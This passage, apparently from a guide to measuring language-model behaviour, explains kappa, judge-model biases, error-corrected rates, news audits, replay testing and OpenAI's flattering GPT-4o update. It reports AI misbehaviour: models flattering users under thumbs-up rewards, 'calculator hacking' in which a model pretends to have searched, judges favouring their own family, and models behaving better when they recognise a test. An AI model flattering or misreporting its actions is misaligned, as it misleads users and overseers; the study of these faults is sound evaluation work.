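To test the rule, people on both sides of the dispute should label the same answers without knowing which version wrote them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable labelling sheet. Its rows were in random order and showed only the request, the response and a menu with the options complied, partial, refused and unsure. But one person labelled all 100 rows, so the study couldn't show whether someone else would have labelled them the same way.

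Suppose a pharmacist who distrusts version B and a manager who wants to switch to it each label 100 answers. For simplicity, they count partial answers as "not a refusal".

| | Manager: refusal | Manager: not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist: refusal | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Pharmacist: not a refusal | 4 | 75 | 79 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, but two people who gave out the same numbers of labels at random would also agree on many. Both would say "refusal" for 0.21 × 0.19, or 4%, of the answers, and both would say "not a refusal" for 0.79 × 0.81, or 64%. That makes 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining 32% the two people achieved:

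> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for kappa here runs from about 0.5 to 0.9.

How good 90% agreement is depends on how much agreement we would expect by chance. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a panel of judge models matched the majority verdict of three people on 45 of 50 answers. About half the answers were refusals, so chance agreement was 50% and kappa was 0.80. If the pharmacist and the manager had each flagged five different answers out of 100, they would also have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been slightly below zero. High raw agreement is therefore very weak evidence when the behaviour is rare.

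Researchers often describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) rightly treats these bands as a convention. Whether a kappa of 0.69 is good enough depends on how small a difference the pharmacy wants to detect.

The ten disagreements are worth reading one by one. If most involve answers that mention a dose only to warn against it, the rule needs another example, and the two scorers should test the new rule on answers they haven't discussed. Splitting a judgement into parts can also show where people differ. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators labelled 48 conversations for flattery and reached 86.1% agreement on the final label. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.46 on one seemingly simple part, whether the user had given the model a cue to respond to.

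With three or more labellers, the rule must also specify how many have to agree before an answer counts as a refusal. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sets an explicit threshold for this. Sometimes the two sides still disagree because they define a term differently, which often happens with "political slant". More labelling won't settle that, but they can report a rate under each definition.

### Using a judge model

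Two people can label 800 answers in a few days, but not 80,000. Many testers use a language model as the judge instead. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write instructions for the judge that contain the rule and the boundary examples.
2. Send it each question and answer without the version name, and ask for a label in a fixed form.
3. Compare its labels with people's labels on a practice set, and improve the instructions where it goes wrong.
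4. Fix the instructions, the judge's version and its settings, then compare its labels with people's on a held-out sample, which nobody used in step 3.

The held-out sample matters because the judge's instructions can become fitted to quirks of the practice set. The judge may then score the practice answers accurately but do worse on new ones.

AI judges of flattery agree with people fairly well. *SyPS* reports 86.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.73, after leaving out unclear cases. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o matched the majority of three people on 81.5% of 300 answers, with a kappa of 0.63. The people agreed with each other 75.2% of the time. Agreement with the majority can be higher because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found higher agreement between a model and individual people than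 between the people themselves, and shows how this can happen. If a judge is right 93% of the time and each person 84%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will agree with a person about 79% of the time and two people will agree about 73% of the time.

Agreement rates can make judges look better than they are. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. Part of this gap may come from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out.

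Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether a judge tends to miss real cases or raise false alarms, so testers should report the rate of each error. The published figures for 50 answers in *PersistBench* (2026) imply that its judge missed 6 of the 31 that people considered sycophantic (19%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 19 (26%). On a large set of mostly harmless answers, it would raise far more false alarms than it found real cases.

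Judges tend to err by calling too many answers refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, all five of the panel's mistakes were answers that it called refusals and most people did not. The same was true of seven of the eight disagreements in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. If version B gives more partial answers than version A, a judge with this bias will exaggerate the rise in refusals.

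Adding a second judge helps to find doubtful cases, but two judges can agree and both be wrong. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), people reviewed 100 randomly chosen answers on which two judges had agreed, and changed ten from "pass" to "sycophantic". Getting the same verdict from one judge twice is even weaker evidence. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts when the test was repeated, although both clearly favoured answers in one position.

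### What sways a judge's verdict

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured several such biases in old and new judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers. The researchers then changed something that should not affect the choice and counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judge got the same prompt twice.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
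|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer with redundant text | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Rewrite an answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |

*Changed verdicts per 100, beyond chance.*

The best-known bias, towards an answer's position, has almost disappeared from these newer judges but is still severe in some older open-weight models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four such families and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. A tester can deal with this by asking in both orders and counting a tie if the verdicts conflict.

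Tone and citations affect the newer judges' scores more, though the table may overstate how unreasonable this is. An emotional rewrite can also make an explanation less clear, and a lower score for an invented citation may be justified.

Length no longer has a consistent effect on judges' verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while the 2026 judges penalize them. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found both patterns among models from 2024 and 2025. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 chose the longer one 44 percentage points more often than the shorter, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one 12 points more often. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, even for some of the same models. But they used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in many ways besides length, so their test could have missed a preference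 that shows up when only the length changes.

Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of his five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown (the marks that produce headings, bold text and lists) over plain prose with the same content. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version 76 points more often, and GPT-4o 10 points more often. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges with a strong preference. That gap is wide, although the human sample is very small.

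A judge may rate answers from its own model family highly because they are good, which makes favouritism hard to measure. When Awuni and colleagues compared how each judge treated its own family and the others, Qwen appeared to favour itself by 16 points and Yi not at all. But Qwen gave the best answers of the four families and Yi the worst. They then compared how different judges rated the same answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, while Yi's won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. By this measure, all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

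Some studies find this in only some model families. *Play Favorites* (2025) also allowed for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *UDA* (2025), some judges rated their own answers lower than other judges did. A tester who compares two companies' models should therefore use a judge from a third company, or several judges.

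Most of these results come from judges choosing between two answers. Lukassen and colleagues did not test judges that label answers one at a time, as the pharmacy's judge would. The staff can easily check their judge by adding headings or a few redundant sentences to 50 answers and seeing whether the labels change.

### Style in public rankings

People respond to style too, which affects leaderboards built on their votes. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then gives each model a strength score, choosing the scores whose differences best predict which model wins.

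In August 2024, many users wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, recalculated the ranking with style as a separate influence. In simplified form, their model is

> log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + w × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The votes determine both the weight w and the strengths. If long answers win more often whichever model writes them, w accounts for that advantage and the strengths no longer include it. The researchers added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

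GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length mattered far more than formatting. In the later figures of LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient was 0.238 for length and at most 0.029 for any formatting feature. Answers with a positive tone also did better than neutral or negative ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard, which controls for length, markdown and loading time.

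The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one, because longer answers may win by explaining more, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this from a liking for length itself. Someone who says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was underrated is relying on the adjusted ranking, and should say so. The original ranking may be more useful to a reader who likes long, formatted answers.

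### Correcting a rate for scoring errors

Suppose a judge flags 6% of an app's answers as flattering. On the held-out sample, it flagged 80% of the flattering answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The 6% therefore includes some answers that aren't flattering and omits some that are, so it isn't the actual rate of flattery.

The flagged answers are the true cases that the judge caught plus the clean answers that it wrongly flagged. If p is the true rate, then

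> 0.06 = 0.80 × p + 0.03 × (1 − p)

Even if there were no flattery at all, the judge would flag 3% of answers. Each true case then adds to the flagged share, because the judge flags true cases 80% of the time instead of 3%, a difference of 77 points. To find p, the tester subtracts the 3% from the 6% and divides what is left by 0.77:

> p = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77 = 3.9%

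Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this correction for the judge's errors to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Out of 1,000 answers, about 39 are flattering, and the judge flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the other 961, so nearly half of its 60 flags are false.

A small error in the second rate can change the corrected rate a lot. If the judge clears only 95% of clean answers, the corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.75, or about 1.3%. At 94%, it is zero. Below 94%, the formula gives a negative rate, which means at least one of the estimates is wrong.

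Testers know both error rates only from a limited number of labelled answers, so they have to carry that uncertainty through to the result. If f is the flagged share of n answers, s the share of true cases caught among m₁ labelled ones, and c the share of clean answers cleared among m₀, then approximately

> variance of p = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Suppose the judge scored 10,000 answers, and people had labelled 200 clean answers and 50 flattering ones to check it. The usual interval for the flagged share is 5.5% to 6.5%. The interval for the corrected rate is about 0.8% to 7.0%. Lee and colleagues use a refinement for small samples that lowers it to between almost zero and 6.7%. Nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the 200 clean answers. With 2,000 clean answers, the interval would be roughly 3% to 5%.

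If people had labelled 250 of the app's answers at random and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 2.4 points either way, compared with 3.1. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena data and found that none did better than using the same number of human labels without a judge. GPT-4.1-mini did do better on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. A judge helps most when it is very accurate and the behaviour is common.

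The judge has to make mistakes at the same rates on the labelled sample as on the app's answers, but the sample doesn't need the same proportion of flattering answers. Too many hard cases in the sample will make the judge look less accurate than it is. If the tester picks answers according to the judge's own labels, as *SyPS* did to get a balanced sample, the tester needs to reweight the error rates before using them in the formula.

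When testers compare two versions of a model, a judge with the same error rates on both will understate the difference between them. With the rates above, a true difference of 6 points would look like 4.6. If the judge's error rates differ between versions, it can show a difference where none exists. Suppose both versions of the pharmacy's model refuse 20% of questions, and the judge catches 90% of refusals from each. It correctly marks 97% of version A's other answers as non-refusals, but only 90% of version B's, because B adds longer warnings. The judge will then flag 20.4% of A's answers and 26% of B's as refusals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks testers to justify using one set of error rates for two models, and warns that when models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

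### Counting without judgement

When the disputed behaviour is an event in a log, counting it is better than asking a judge for an opinion of the transcript. For example, if programmers say that a coding tool edits files without reading them first, a program can go through the session logs and count the edits to files the tool had not read first. The program applies the same rule to every session, and tone and length can't influence it. Running a model's code against tests is similar, because code that returns the wrong result fails however well the model explains it.

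A count can miss what people are arguing about. A tool may open a file and ignore its contents, or read it through a search command that the counting program doesn't recognize as reading. Code can pass every test and still be messy and hard to maintain. The opposite happened in the 2023 dispute about GPT-4, when LeetCode rejected working code because of the formatting marks around it.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a search for typical refusal phrases agreed with each of the three human annotators less often than a trained classifier did. Counting words is therefore a risky way to score refusals, though it is especially tempting there. The pharmacy would have similar trouble if it searched for a number followed by "mg". The search would miss "two tablets", and it would count an answer that repeated the customer's own figure but declined to say whether it was safe.

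The staff can check such a program the same way they check a judge model, by comparing its results with people's labels on a held-out sample and calculating both error rates. A program that searches for doses makes the same mistakes every time, so rerunning it won't reveal them.

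## Measuring behaviour in real use

The pharmacy's test covered 400 questions from its own records. After the chain switches to version B, customers will ask about new medicines, argue with answers they don't like and type things the sample didn't include. To find out how often the helpline refuses them, the staff have to look at real conversations. They can do this in five main ways. One of these, an outside audit, is close to a controlled test because the auditor picks the questions.

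| Design | Inputs | Procedure | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's own logs | One person's or team's sessions | Count a defined event by date | A rate over time for that user | The user's tasks and habits also change |
| Public or donated conversations | Chats that people agreed to share | Score the answers, or have a current model write new ones | Rates across many users | The people who share differ from those who don't, and the chats get old |
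| A developer's automated classification | The developer's own traffic | A model labels each conversation and the company publishes totals | Shares of users, conversations or messages | Outsiders can't check the labels |
| An outside audit | Realistic questions | Auditors put them to several products and experts score the answers | An error rate for each product | The rate depends on the choice of questions |
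| A randomised trial in a product | Whatever the users type | Software gives each user the old or new version at random | The effect of the change | It shows effects only on what the company measures |

### Logs and donated conversations

Coding tools save a record of every session, and most chat apps let users export their history. These records contain exactly what the user typed. A user can pick a clearly defined event, count it week by week and look for a sudden change, as Stella Laurenzo did with 6,852 Claude Code session files.

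But the user's questions may also have changed. If the nurse moved to intensive care in September, she would be asking about riskier medicines, and refusals could rise even if the app had stayed the same. She can partly allow for this by comparing the August and October refusal rates for each medicine separately.

Donated conversations come from many more people. WildChat is a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their chats published without identifying details. The answers are far too old to be evidence about current models, but a tester can reuse the users' messages.

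In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these chats and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final answer for every chat. A judge model then checked the answers for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, such as harassment and lying about tools. Both researchers work at OpenAI, so they could compare the results with rates from at least about 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations per model.

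For three of the models, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The real rates ranged from very low to 10,000 times higher, so researchers can use WildChat to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to check whether a fault's rate has doubled.

It did much worse on six behaviours connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Its errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the other behaviours. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the chats contained no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. Newer collections such as SWE-chat, a public set of sessions with coding agents, may help.

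Anyone can use public chats to compare rival companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies this way, but they used an OpenAI model as the judge and warn that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the agreement is only weak evidence against this bias.

### What a developer can count

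Developers can classify more conversations than anyone else can. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The model assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work, rated the user's expertise at the task and judged whether the session had succeeded.

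Anthropic checked some of these labels against data that its software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code showed code changes in that data. Success is harder to check, because the company can't see whether anyone went on to use the result. It also reported "verified success", which requires concrete evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate expertise in 28% to 33%. The analysis covers only interactive sessions, not automated use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

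OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers a much more sensitive topic, giving rough estimates of how many users show signs of mental distress.

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

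In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

All of these figures describe users. OpenAI also reported on ChatGPT's own behaviour, estimating that its updated GPT-5 model gave 65% fewer answers that fell short of the company's guidelines in conversations about psychosis and mania, and about 80% fewer in those about emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates before and after the update. A fall from 30% to 10.5% and a fall from 3% to 1.05% are both reductions of 65%, but users would still get such answers ten times as often in the first case.

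False alarms are an even bigger problem here than for a judge of flattery, because the cases are so rare. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, a classifier that wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others will raise about as many false alarms as there are real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases.

The clinicians who scored ChatGPT's answers agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If about half of the answers were undesirable, that would be a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.42 to 0.54. OpenAI warns that it is still refining its definitions, so next year's figures may not be comparable with these.

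### How the same data can show "rare" and "common"

In the post with these figures, OpenAI calls conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". The Decoder multiplied the same percentages by roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal thinking. Both descriptions are fair, because a very small share of a total this large is still many people.

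Suppose that a chatbot praises a bad plan in 0.1% of its conversations. Each user has 50 conversations a month, and the chatbot writes ten messages in each. In 1% of conversations, the user asks for an opinion on a plan, and the bad praise happens only there, in one message per conversation. If cases are independent, the chance that a user meets at least one in a month is

> 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

The table shows how the result changes with the denominator.

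| Share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's messages | 0.01% |
| All conversations | 0.1% |
| Users in a month | 4.9% |
| Conversations about a plan | 10% |
| Users in a year | 45% |

With 100 million users, five million such conversations would occur each month. The company could say that 99.99% of its messages are free of the problem while a critic says that it affects nearly half of all users within a year, and both would be right. For a user who is about to ask for an opinion on a plan, the 10% figure is the relevant one.

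The 4.9% figure assumes that cases are independent, but they usually cluster because the same person often returns with the same problem. As with sticky routing, clustered cases affect fewer people. If each affected user gets five cases a month, only 1% of users are affected.

OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. If users sent an average of 20 messages a week and signs of psychosis or mania were spread randomly across messages, a rate of 0.01% of messages would affect 0.2% of users. OpenAI reported 0.07% of users, which would mean that each flagged user sent about three flagged messages. The average of 20 is an assumption, which a company could make unnecessary by publishing the number of flagged messages per affected user.

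Anyone reporting a rate should state what it is a share of and what period it covers. It also helps to give at least two rates, one per conversation and one per user.

### The news-answer audit

Outsiders can measure how often chatbots get the news wrong by asking them questions about it. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest audits of this kind. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", came from audiences' searches.

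Journalists scored 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant issue in 45%. An accuracy issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

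The last column comes from the counts in the audit's appendix and leaves out misquotations, which the journalists scored separately. Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue, but it did slightly better than the others on general factual accuracy. Its problems were with sources, which it often failed to link to or described wrongly. Those failures matter a great deal to a broadcaster and to any reader who wants to check an answer. The 76% is the share of Gemini's answers with a significant issue of any kind, so citing it as the share that were false misreads the audit.

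The 45% is an average over 30 questions, and the rate varied widely between them. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" A list with more questions like the first would have produced a much lower average. The organisers chose questions on which most broadcasters had published something, whatever their difficulty, so the 45% is not an estimate for all the news questions people ask. It also doesn't cover other uses of chatbots. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, about 10% of people in a 2026 survey used chatbots for news each week.

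The conditions were close to ordinary use but not identical. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few people would type and which may have made sourcing harder for the assistants. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted those blocks for the audit, which gave the assistants better material.

The scorers also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between them, but a general dislike of AI answers could still have affected the scores. Including answers written by people would have shown how often the same journalists find significant issues in human work.

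#### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC had run an earlier audit in December 2024. Among the answers that BBC journalists scored, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in that audit to 37% of 237 in the later one. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would be about 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the two rounds also differed in method. The first used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which should have made the second round's results look worse. The organisers also had to settle the 30 shared questions further in advance for the second round, so it probably had fewer about fast-moving stories, which assistants find hard. That should have made its results look better. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out, and EBU claims only that the comparison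 gives a sense of direction.

Audits also go out of date quickly. By the time this one appeared in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). That figure describes products from the spring of 2025, and only a new audit could show whether it still holds. When the audit came out, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.

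The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a later audit, from May 2026, in which the start-up Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The difference between the broadcasters' 45% and Forum AI's 90% isn't evidence that chatbots have got worse, because Forum AI measured something else, used different questions and chatbots, and had its own AI model do the scoring.

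### When the users change and the model doesn't

Field data come from users who are willing to share them, so the measured rate of a behaviour can differ between groups of users even when the model is the same.

People who donate conversations probably leave out the most private ones. WildChat's users knew that strangers would read their chats, so few are likely to have discussed an illness or a divorce. People who complain have usually had trouble, and one viral post can start a wave of complaints. Developers sometimes select cases on purpose. OpenAI has judge models search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse, then assess whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the share of faults in such a sample is not a sound estimate of the share in all conversations.

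A product can seem to improve just because some users leave. Suppose that 1,000 customers each ask the pharmacy's helpline one question a month. The helpline refuses to answer 10% of the 900 who ask about ordinary medicines and 60% of the 100 who ask about strong painkillers, which is 15% overall. The next month, 80 of the people with questions about painkillers have stopped using the helpline. The overall refusal rate drops to 11%, although the rate for each kind of question is the same as before.

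A change in tasks can have the same effect. Anthropic found that fixing broken code fell from 33% of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, while writing and data analysis grew. If 30% of fixing sessions and 5% of all others went badly in both months, the overall share of bad sessions would have fallen from 13.3% to 9.8% with no improvement in the tool. The share can also rise without the tool getting worse when a product becomes popular with beginners, who succeed less often.

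The simplest way to correct for a shift in tasks is to calculate the rate separately for each kind of task, then average those rates with the same weights in both periods. In the example, the result would be 13.3% both times. When Anthropic compared experts with novices, it similarly matched sessions on the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. Both methods correct only for recorded differences.

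The tester can use a fixed cohort, a group of users picked before the change and followed through it, so that newcomers can't affect the result. The tester also has to count the people who leave, because they may have had the worst experience. Users in a fixed cohort still learn over time, and those who have had several refusals may start to word their questions differently.

A comparison group helps separate the effect of an update from the effects of events that reach all users at once, such as an election or the start of the school year. Suppose flattery rises from 4% to 7% of conversations among users who received an update, and from 4% to 5% among users who did not. The best estimate of the update's effect is then two percentage points instead of three, assuming the two groups would have changed equally without the update.

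Comparison groups sometimes arise by accident. For example, Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 barely affected customers who used Claude through Google's Vertex AI. If complaints about Sonnet 4 had risen just as much among Vertex customers doing similar work, the fault could not have been the main cause of the rise.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer can also keep the users' inputs fixed and change the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before a release:

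1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, each with everything that came before it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have a judge model label the answers, and use the share with each kind of misbehaviour as a forecast.
4. After the release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Replaying users' conversations with a different model combines the strengths of field measurement and a controlled test, because real users wrote the inputs and the tester changes only the model. It also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make the model behave better than usual. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of items in standard evaluations.

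The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before they looked at the real rates. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in seven.

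The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rate would continue worked about as well overall as replay, which was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Replay was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed a lot. Forecasts are most useful in those cases, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So even the developer, with the right model and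 real inputs, made inaccurate forecasts when it did not reproduce the rest of the deployed system.

Replay has other limits. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The new model writes only one answer, following the old model's earlier ones, so the test can't show how the conversation would have developed with the new model from the start. Replay will also usually miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

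Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. Someone comparing only the week before a release with the week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model, so comparing several weeks on each side is better.

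### Randomised trials

Random assignment removes most of these problems. If software randomly chooses which users get the new version, both groups contain similar people doing similar tasks during the same news events and holidays. Any difference between the groups then comes from either chance or the new version.

The software should randomize by user rather than by conversation, because someone who switches between versions may carry habits from one to the other. Analysts then have to cluster standard errors by user, as with repeated prompts.

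Detecting changes in rare behaviours requires large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a behaviour's rise from 0.1% to 0.15% of conversations, a company needs about 78,000 independent conversations in each group, and more if cases cluster by user. A trial with a few thousand users can show that people like a new version and still miss a serious fault that affects one conversation in a thousand.

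A large test doesn't help if the company doesn't measure the behaviour in question. OpenAI's A/B test of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o had this weakness.

### How OpenAI released a flattering model

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and training makes those that score well on a set of reward signals more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each gets.

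The April update combined several changes meant to improve how the model used feedback, memory and recent information. Each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

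Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- **Offline tests** generally looked good, but those required for a release did not measure flattery, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.
- **The A/B test** suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. They did not name flattery as the problem, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time.

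The favourable ratings in the A/B test were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the model to earn more thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to judge whether it was better, so a model that had learned to flatter users would have scored well. Answers that please users today may also serve them badly over time, and OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

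OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". According to Willison (2025), OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the A/B test over its testers.

That is right, but a company can't stop every release because somebody feels uneasy. OpenAI could have run a small test, for example by giving the old and new versions a few hundred bad business plans and counting how often each one praised them. A test like that takes a day or two, and it would have given the company a number to weigh against its other measurements.

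OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, which worried OpenAI because some users rely on ChatGPT for emotional support. OpenAI hurriedly changed the system prompt on Sunday night, then needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version for everyone.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, but in its two accounts OpenAI didn't say how many of them took part in the A/B test, how large the difference in ratings was or how often the new version flattered its users. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much more flattering the update made ChatGPT.

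OpenAI promised afterwards to add tests for flattery to its release process and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try certain updates early, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

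In October 2025, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Replaying real conversations could also have helped in April 2025, because the method doesn't depend on whether users like the answers, but only if the judge model was checking for the right behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll tracked 19 behaviours in 2026, including emotional reliance, but none is called flattery or sycophancy.

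## A dispute followed from complaint to cause

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed issue 42796 on the GitHub page where users report faults in Claude Code. The issue's title called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). On 23 April, Anthropic confirmed that three of its own changes had made Claude Code worse.

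The dates show that Anthropic's three changes explain very little of what Laurenzo had reported, although the second document could easily be read as the explanation of the first.

### What the logs measured

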